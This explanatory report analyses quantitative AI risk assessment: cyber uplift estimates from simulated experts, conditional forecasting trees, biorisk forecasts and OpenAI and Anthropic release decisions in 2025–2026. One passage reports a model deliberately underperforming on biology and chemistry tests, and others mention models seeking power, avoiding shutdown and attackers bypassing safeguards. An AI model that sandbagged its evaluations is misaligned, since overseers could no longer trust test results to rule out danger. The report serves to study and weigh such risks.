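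Seven of the nine scenarios showed more damage with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found another cause, which lies in the shape of the estimates. For quantities they used a distribution with

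mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

Suppose a baseline quantity has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 60, which gives a mean of 16.8. A simulated expert who thinks AI changes nothing might keep the most likely value at 10 but narrow the range to between 8 and 12. The mean would then be 10, so the quantity would appear to fall by 40 per cent.

### How much AI adds

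For the ransomware scenario, the simulation with the AI of October 2025 gives a most likely total of $103 million, close to the baseline of $102 million. The two figures were calculated differently, so their closeness does not show that AI adds nothing. The baseline is the product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. For several steps of the attack, the estimates extend further below the most likely value than above it, and one low draw lowers the whole product. The simulated peak for the chance of success is only 1.6 per cent, and simulating the baseline would probably have lowered the baseline total too.

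Multiplying the most likely values in all three cases gives a fairer comparison. The right-hand column is for an AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks. The AI-assisted values come from the simulated experts.

| Factor | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
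| Damage per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| **Damage per year** | **$104m** | **$258m** | **$590m** |

The baseline here is $104 million because the damage per success is not rounded down to $0.8 million. On these figures, the AI of October 2025 multiplies the damage by 2.5, and an AI that solves every task multiplies it by 5.7. Murray and colleagues warn that a product of most likely values has no clear statistical meaning, so the table is useful for comparing the columns but not for predicting losses. The prediction is also uncertain, since in the simulation the yearly damage with the AI of October 2025 ranges from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th.

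The chance of success accounts for the largest part of the increase in both columns, followed by the number of groups. Attempts per group matter much less. The factor with the largest effect varies across the nine scenarios, but it is never attempts per group.

That last finding depends on what limits the number of attacks a criminal group attempts. Murray and colleagues estimate that an attempt takes about five person-days on average. If working time is the limit, an AI that halved the time per attempt could double the number of attempts. The simulated experts' estimate of that number rose only from 200 to 215. Their stated reasons were that more attacks would draw more police attention and that people would still have to supervise the AI.

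A case from 2025 suggests that an uplift of under a tenth may be too low. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. At that rate one person would attack about 200 organisations a year, as many as the model assigns to a group of ten. The attack was of a somewhat different type, and a case that made the news can't establish a typical rate, but it is still hard to reconcile with so small an uplift.

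### The same multiplier on different baselines

A multiplier of 2.5 adds about $150 million a year to a baseline of $102 million. If the records of successful attacks are right, the baseline is $285 million and the same multiplier adds about $430 million. A high multiplier can also add less harm than a low one if it applies to a small baseline. Tripling a loss of $1 million adds $2 million, while a 10 per cent increase in a loss of $1 billion adds $100 million.

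A multiplier can't be used to forecast a type of attack that hasn't happened yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs who attack the control systems of a uranium plant. The baseline number of such attacks is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero. An analyst would have to estimate the number of AI-assisted attacks directly, without data from past cases.

The baseline must also fit the decision. SaferAI compares a world where attackers use AI with one where they get no benefit from it. A developer about to release a model needs to know what attackers would do with the models they already have. If attackers have the AI of October 2025 and the new model can solve every benchmark task, release raises the yearly damage in the table from $258 million to $590 million, an increase of $332 million. Measured from the baseline without AI, the increase would be $486 million, but $154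 million of that comes from AI that attackers already have, and withholding the new model would not prevent it.

### Conservative, but towards less danger

Murray and colleagues use the word "conservative" for three inputs. They describe the simulated experts as similar to the more conservative human experts. They told one of the simulated specialists to estimate conservatively what attackers can do. Where a developer had run only 37 of the 42 Cybench tasks, they conservatively assumed that its model would have failed the other five.

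All three conservative assumptions lower the estimated uplift. Conservative values in the reactor studies overstated the danger, but these understate how much AI helps attackers, so a developer can't cite them as a safety margin in favour of release.

| Assumption | Do the authors call it conservative? | Effect on estimated harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated experts estimate the quantities | Yes | Lower |
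| One simulated specialist doubts attackers' abilities | Yes | Lower |
| The model would fail the five missing Cybench tasks | Yes | Lower in principle, none here |
| Attackers have full use of the AI | No | Higher |
| Defenders don't respond | No | Higher |
| AI barely affects steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time | No | Lower |

The assumption about the five missing tasks lowers the Cybench score from about 54 to 48 per cent. The lower score credits the model with the 20 easiest tasks, and the higher one with the 22 or 23 easiest. Both scores lead to the same estimates because the experts had judged only a selection of tasks, including the 19th and the 24th but none in between.

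The assumption that attackers have full access to the AI could matter far more. Murray and colleagues make it because attackers can still get around the safeguards on leading models. They suggest a later version could include the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. This probability should multiply only the harm that AI adds, since groups without AI would carry on as before. If one group in four got past the safeguards, the AI of October 2025 would add about $39 million a year in the table instead of $154 million.

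SaferAI made the last assumption in the table to save the experts' time. It didn't ask them about steps that already succeed at least 85 per cent of the time, which are four of the nine in the ransomware scenario. The chance that all four succeed is 58.5 per cent, so perfect AI help with them would multiply the damage by 1.7. Some of the assumptions in the table raise the total and others lower it, so nobody can tell from the labels whether it is too high or too low.

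### Inputs that rise and fall together

Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps in a cyberattack can understate the risk. The same method understated the risk in the choice between releasing and withholding a model, because both failures were more likely with a strong model.

Suppose an attack has two steps, and the attackers' AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. Each step succeeds with probability 10 per cent if the AI is weak and 50 per cent if it is strong. The mean for each step is 30 per cent, and multiplying the means gives the attack a 9 per cent chance of success. This is too low, because the attack succeeds with probability 1 per cent if the AI is weak and 25 per cent if it is strong, which averages 13 per cent.

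The error grows with the number of steps. With five steps, multiplying the means gives 0.24 per cent, but the true average is 1.56 per cent, more than six times as high. Multiplying the means can also overstate the damage, as it does when a group that makes more attempts is more likely to get caught and so less likely to succeed.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem. They ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and they link the factors to test scores, so a more capable AI can improve many factors at once. Each run of their simulation takes all its values from one expert, so an optimist's answers are not mixed with a pessimist's. Froolow's simulation of Carlsmith's tree, by contrast, could combine answers from six people in one run.

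The model leaves out some dependencies. It treats each step as either a success or a failure, although real attackers may succeed only partly, for instance by getting in but leaving traces that make later steps harder. Linking each factor to both benchmarks would capture more of the connection between skills, but would require 25 estimates per factor instead of five, one for each combination of the five levels on one benchmark and the five on the other.

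### Adding defences to a network

A Bayesian network makes such connections explicit in a diagram. Arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it, with a probability for every combination of causes. SaferAI's scenarios are simple networks of this kind. In the paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose using networks to work out when the cyber risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. Most AI companies define their cyber thresholds by what a model can do, without estimating the resulting harm. The paper's case study on phishing covers both how AI helps attackers and AI-based countermeasures.

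The two-step attack shows how new evidence changes the probabilities in a network. The strength of the AI is a common cause, with an arrow to each step. If the first step succeeds, the probability that the AI is strong rises from 50 to 83 per cent, because success is five times as likely with a strong AI. The chance of success at the second step then rises from 30 to 43 per cent. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.433 gives the correct probability that both steps succeed, 13 per cent.

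An analyst can add a defence in the same way. Suppose that defenders install better filters in 60 per cent of the worlds with strong AI and 20 per cent of those with weak AI, and that the filters halve the chance of a successful attack. The average chance falls from 13 to about 9 per cent. Treating the defence as unrelated to the AI's strength would give 10.4 per cent, which is too high because defenders are more likely to act where the threat is greater.

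Attackers would then respond to the filters, which is hard to represent in a Bayesian network. Its arrows can't form a loop, so the filters can't depend on the attackers' methods while those methods depend on the filters. The usual solution is to copy the network for each month or year, with arrows from one period to the next. This adds variables, and each needs its own probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and with ten causes it needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues report that such networks are hard to scale and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them.

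### Missing checks and ageing scores

Jackson and colleagues list validation among the open questions that researchers must settle before anyone can use either SaferAI's scenarios or the threshold networks on a large scale, but they do not try to settle these questions themselves. SaferAI's comparison of human and simulated experts tests whether the two sets of estimates agree, not whether either is accurate.

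Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are few data on harm directly traceable to AI. They suggest that yearly losses could serve as a check. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses don't change, something is wrong with the model. Smaller errors would be harder to detect. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in a year, and the average cost of recovery nearly halved. If AI had multiplied the damage by 2.5 over the same period, falling costs could have hidden most of the increase.

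The benchmark scores also go out of date quickly. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20 per cent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55 per cent by October 2025. The BountyBench score was already old when SaferAI used it, because nobody had added newer models to the public results. A straight line through the last two Cybench scores reaches 100 per cent in the summer of 2026. This crude extrapolation suggests that the column for an AI that solves every task, which was hypothetical in 2025, may now be the more relevant one. That column is also the model's highest setting, so once AI systems solve every task, further improvements will not raise the score or the estimated damage, even if they make the systems more useful to attackers.

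## Conditional forecasts and the early events that would change them

SaferAI's experts made conditional forecasts when they estimated what attackers would do if an AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Such forecasts can also link a distant catastrophe to events that people will see much sooner, so a developer or government can decide in advance which news should change its plans. Choosing these events is hard because most candidates would hardly change anyone's estimate.

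### Finding the events

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for informative events by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers found the experts through the project's funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 above 10 per cent.

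A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event raises or lowers the probability of one final outcome, here extinction. The interviewees first gave their overall probability of extinction. They then named an event, usually by 2030, that they thought was at least 10 per cent likely and would change this probability a lot. Assuming it had happened, they named a further sign of danger by 2050, and then another by 2070. They estimated the risk of extinction again after each event.

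The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions precise enough for someone to mark true or false later. One question is whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030. Freezing the assets of 1 per cent of a country's population for a year would count, as would keeping 5 per cent of its voters from a national election.

Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by five colleagues standing in for the experts, to shorten the list. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts who were worried about AI each answered a random few. Respondents estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. If W is the warning event and H the harm,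 the risk without the event follows from these answers and the overall risk:

P(H | not W) = (P(H) − P(W) × P(H | W)) / (1 − P(W)).

Forecasters can easily give probabilities that contradict each other. If an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening and the risk after it is 10 per cent, the overall risk must be at least 2 per cent, so a forecaster who gives those figures can't also put the overall risk at 1 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this mistake at first, and asked them in the survey to revise such answers.

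### Value of information

The institute ranked the questions by their value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a serious harm at 10 per cent, and a warning event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The forecaster would raise that estimate to 28 per cent if the event happened and lower it to 5.5 per cent if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new estimates must average to the original one (0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 10), because a forecaster who expected the answer to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already.

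To score the question, the institute measures how far each answer moves the estimate from *q* to *p*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

In the example, this is 0.128 if the event happens and 0.013 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.2 × 0.128 + 0.8 × 0.013 = 0.036. The highest possible average for someone who starts at 10 per cent is 0.325, and only a question that settles whether the harm will happen could reach it. The warning event scores about 11 per cent of that maximum.

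This score measures how much an estimate moves, but a decision-maker should care about the answer only if it could change the decision. Suppose the harm would be a loss of 100 units and can happen only if a developer releases a model, while withholding the model brings no gain or loss. The developer's break-even risk then depends on the size of the gain from release.

| Gain from release | Best choice without the answer | Choice after a warning | Choice without a warning | Value of knowing the answer first |
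|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | withhold | withhold | withhold | 0 |
| 10 | either | withhold | release | 3.6 |
| 20 | release | withhold | release | 1.6 |
| 30 | release | release | release | 0 |

In the third row, releasing now is worth 20 − 10 = 10 units on average. If the developer learned the answer first, it would release only if there was no warning, which is worth 0.8 × (20 − 5.5) = 11.6 units on average. It should therefore wait for the answer if the delay loses less than 1.6 units. The answer is worth most when the developer is undecided. It is worth nothing in the first and last rows because the developer would make the same decision whether the estimate rose to 28 per cent or fell to 5.5.

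An event can also change the estimate without affecting the choice if it adds the same risk to both options. The theft of a model did this in the choice between releasing and withholding. If the warning event did the same, the question would still score 11 per cent.

### The highest-scoring questions

Most of the scores in the institute's study were low. The table gives each group's average score on seven of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum. The question about human-level AI came from a forecasting website.

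| Event | By | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think small groups will be able to make extinction-level pathogens | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
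| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No capable AI system passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI matches human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Most of the 3.6 per cent came from one superforecaster, who gave AI systems only a 0.5 per cent chance of shutting people out but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if that happened. Half of this person's total risk was therefore in worlds where the event happens, and their score was 25 per cent. The other seven must have averaged about half a per cent. With so few respondents, none of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant.

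The two groups sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same event. If no capable AI system passes tests of alignment by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimates by half, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest the superforecasters took the event as a sign that nobody had built AI that capable.

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions from forecasting websites. But people on those sites tend to choose questions that interest them for their own sake, so questions chosen to be informative ought to score higher. Timing is a bigger limitation for anyone planning a release. The experts' scores averaged 0.6 per cent for the 2030 questions and 5.9 per cent for the later ones, which might not be answered until 2070, too late to inform a developer's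 decision.

Several moderate warnings could still add up to a strong one. Seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of the first four events in the table. Their combined estimate was 0.9 per cent overall, about 10 per cent if all four happened and about 0.3 per cent if none did. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the earlier survey. McCaslin and colleagues think recent events or the exercise itself may have changed these two forecasters' minds.

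### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The eight superforecasters had already taken part in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks they read, debated and looked for early events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

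The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged in their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

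The events that mattered most to the concerned group involved alignment and alignment research. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations that an AI would seek power and do harm. Both groups would change their estimates if METR or a similar organisation found by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments that AI is dangerous but would take a demonstration seriously, while the concerned group would worry less if years of progress produced no such finding. Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. The near-term economic effects of AI mattered little to either group, though they are a common topic of debate.

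The answer to one of the best early questions would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The averaging rule partly explains why the figure is so small. A sceptic at 0.12 per cent who thinks some event would justify a 20 per cent risk can give that event at most a 0.6 per cent chance, since 0.006 × 20 = 0.12. The concerned group could in principle expect good news to lower their forecast to the sceptics' level, but the participants found no event before 2030 that would lower it that far.

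Much of the disagreement was about what happens later. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI will exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This agreement may come partly from counting more outcomes than existential catastrophe and partly from looking beyond 2100.

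The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this might be because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that an argument is probably weak if it doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records. This reader was assuming that skill at short-term forecasts carries over to the risk of extinction. In its 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 questions with known answers and their views on long-term risks.

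### The risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's next study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), covered harm within a few years and measures that governments and companies could take. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had acquired various abilities by early 2026. The institute's summary gives the experts' medians.

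| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their most advanced models' weights private and prevent users from bypassing the models' restrictions. The other was a legal requirement for sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together they would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI adds to the annual probability of an epidemic. If such an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year, which a government can compare with the cost of screening.

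The 0.4 per cent figure applies only if both safeguards are in place, so a developer can't use it in a forecast without accounting for the chance that they won't be. If there were a 50 per cent chance of having both, and the risk otherwise stayed at 1.25 per cent, the overall risk would be 0.83 per cent. The 0.4 per cent estimate also doesn't separate the effects of the two safeguards, and the developer controls only one of them.

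Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025, before the study came out. If the experts meant their conditional answers literally, the typical estimate for 2028 should then have risen from 0.3 to about 1.5 per cent.

A later survey suggests that it did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028. The work began after August 2025 and used a slightly broader definition, which also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. The samples differed, and some respondents may not have known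 about o3's result. But people may also take an ability less seriously once a model has it, perhaps because they had pictured a system that was better at everything else too.

The median also doesn't show how much the 77 disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

### How accurate the panels have been

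Experts have underestimated other advances in AI as well. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 per cent meant solving five. Earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

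In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a new model before the survey closed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

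Wrong forecasts about AI may reflect fewer separate mistakes than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the institute's staff, reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasts about AI. Abilities in different areas tend to improve together, so a forecaster who misjudges the general pace will get many questions wrong at once. But this is a bigger problem for someone using a conditional tree, because the same error can affect every branch.

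Underestimating the chance of an early warning event makes the estimate of overall risk too low, even if the conditional forecasts are right. If the warning event in the invented example has a 60 per cent chance of happening instead of 20, the overall risk is 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 19 per cent instead of 10. An analyst can make this correction only if they have kept the conditional forecasts.

Checking whether the harm would be more likely after the event is much harder. Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, and a single year without an epidemic is consistent with a risk of either 0.3 or 1.5 per cent. The best evidence comes from a laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues' median forecaster expected 27 per cent of novices with AI to complete the main tasks, but only 5 per cent did. After learning this, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates of the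 outbreak risk, nine raised theirs and 30 made no change. The median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent.

Forecasters may therefore predict that AI will pass a test later than it does, and also overestimate how much it will help in practice once it has passed. These errors would partly cancel in an estimate of overall risk, but a developer whose model has just passed the test would be left with the overestimate when forecasting what happens next.

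Conditional forecasts are easy to misquote. In the 2026 survey, experts gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. On the same condition, they gave a 75 per cent chance of arrival by 2065, or about 60 per cent overall, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065.

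### Conditional and causal forecasts

An accurate conditional forecast can still be a bad guide to action. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the economy might be worse if the Democrats win an election, but only because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, an alarming test result may be good evidence of danger, but cancelling the test would not make anyone safer.

The same problem affects release decisions, because developers release the models they think are safe. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the developer releases 90 per cent of safe models but only 10 per cent of dangerous ones. A withheld model still carries some risk, since someone might steal it.

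| | Risk if released | Risk if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 2% | 1% |
| Dangerous model | 10% | 6% |
| Any model, given what the developer chose | 2.8% | 5.5% |

Release is more dangerous than withholding for both types of model. But a forecaster who knows only that the developer released the model should put the risk at 2.8 per cent, and one who knows only that the developer withheld it should say 5.5 per cent. The developer should ask forecasters about each type separately and compare release with withholding for the same type, because comparing the two overall figures would wrongly suggest that release reduces the risk.

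Ten such yes-or-no features to hold fixed make 1,024 combinations, too many to put to a panel of people. AI forecasters could answer them all cheaply. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers ordinary questions, and AI systems did significantly worse when the institute tested them on conditional ones about a year earlier. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study how conditional forecasts differ from causal ones. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to measure what that decision caused.

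## Release decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

When a model shows worrying capabilities in testing, its developer can't wait years to see whether harm follows. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore treated a model as dangerous when they can't rule the danger out. In an early example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people obtain biological weapons, so it released the model under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (*System card*, 2025).

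This assumption is conservative because it leads to more safeguards. It is a rule for acting, not an estimate of how likely the danger is. If a forecaster thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a model had some dangerous ability, but entered 100 per cent in a scenario tree because the developer treats the model as having it, the probability of every path that depends on that ability would more than triple.

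### When tests can't rule a danger out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which can search the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent was High in biology but treated it as High. Earlier models had come close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small gains could together bring a model up to it.

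The evidence was mixed. SecureBio gave the agent ten hard questions that require a thorough literature search, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier o3 model. On questions about fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored below the median expert. Seven specialists who each spent several hours with it thought novices would still need practical laboratory skills. It also made mistakes that could set back a partly trained person by months.

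*ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a post by a writer who tracks AI companies' safety claims, says that the agent performed much like o3. If so, OpenAI's reason for caution in July applied almost as well to o3 in April. Comparing each model only with the one before it makes this problem hard to avoid. Five successive gains of 10 per cent, none of which looks alarming alone, compound to 61 per cent.

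GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February. A model meets the definition if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI used three sets of tests, matched to three skills it had found in past attacks that did severe harm. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

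Tests of this kind can rule High capability out but can't establish it. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being High before the tests, a High model always passes, and a model below High passes 30 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is High is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45 per cent.

A fail would have brought it to zero. OpenAI's rule treats the 45 per cent as if it were 100.

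OpenAI's scoring also errs on the side of finding danger. A model passes a scenario in a simulated network if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 56 per cent chance of passing. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios but solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company.

A failed test safely rules out a danger only if the model performed as well as it could. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on biology or chemistry questions. If a High model deliberately fails 10 per cent of the time, a fail in the example above leaves a 3 or 4 per cent chance that the tested model is High. This chance is still low, but it grows quickly if models get better at hiding what they can do.

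### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the next capability level in cybersecurity, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

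The doubt had gone by 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra is the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but this was weak evidence because the model might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

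OpenAI released the model two days later. The public version refuses many requests for advanced cyber work, and at first only a small group of testers could use its full abilities. The company planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### General release, limited release or hold

OpenAI's choice can be drawn as a tree with three options. It can release every ability to everyone, give the public a restricted version and a few testers the full one, or hold the model back. Each option then branches on whether the model really is Critical. The numbers below are invented, on a scale where a serious attack is 100 units of harm, so a 1 per cent chance of one is an expected harm of 1 unit.

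| | General release | Limited release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Expected harm if the model is not Critical | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected harm if it is Critical | 8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Net value if not Critical** | **4** | **3** | **0** |
| **Net value if Critical** | **−3** | **2** | **0** |

Let *c* be the chance that the model is Critical. General release is worth 4 − 7*c* and limited release is worth 3 − *c*. The two are equal when *c* is one in six, or about 17 per cent, so a developer who can't get the chance below that should restrict the model. On these numbers, "we cannot rule it out" is a good enough reason to restrict it, even if the model is probably harmless.

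If the only alternative were to hold the model, general release would be better up to a 57 per cent chance that the model is Critical. Limited release lowers that threshold to 17 per cent because it gives up less of the benefit than holding the model does. If the restrictions annoy customers so much that the benefit of limited release falls from 3.5 to 2, the threshold rises to 42 per cent.

In this example, confirming that the model is Critical would not change the decision, because limited release is the best option whether the chance is 50 or 100 per cent. The quality of the safeguards could change it. If the expected harm from limited release of a Critical model is above 3.5, rather than the 1.5 assumed here, the developer should hold the model. OpenAI's conduct in August fits this reading, since it strengthened and tested safeguards in the weeks before release as well as measuring Astra's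 capabilities.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

| | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
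|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | treated as reached | treated as reached |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | judged not reached | judged not reached |
| Biology safeguards | same level as Opus 4.8 | broader, with limits on some biology research |

In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it assumes that the model does. For CB-2, it uses its best judgement. It may treat the two differently because a false alarm on CB-2 would lead to safeguards against novel weapons that also get in the way of legitimate research.

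The judgement on Opus 5 depends heavily on a comparison with a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5, and no trials with human participants, because it did not expect the model to surpass Mythos 5. But in those tests Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. On image-based virology questions, Opus 5 scored 59 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 56, while experts average 22.

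Anthropic still rated Opus 5 lower than Mythos 5, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one protein and ignore a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, and delivered 17 designs in one run and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. This evidence is useful because short tests can miss problems that appear in long projects. However, the experiment included only three runs, and further training might remove the weakness.

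In June Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Mythos 5 has reached CB-2, and that Opus 5 has reached it in half of those cases. The chance for Opus 5 is then 10 per cent. Under the rule it applies to known weapons, Anthropic would have to decide whether 10 per cent is low enough to count CB-2 as ruled out for Opus 5.

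According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, the earlier CB-2 threshold covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. But a model could give such a team a lot of help without replacing a world-leading specialist, so a finding of "not reached" may rule out less under the new wording than under the old.

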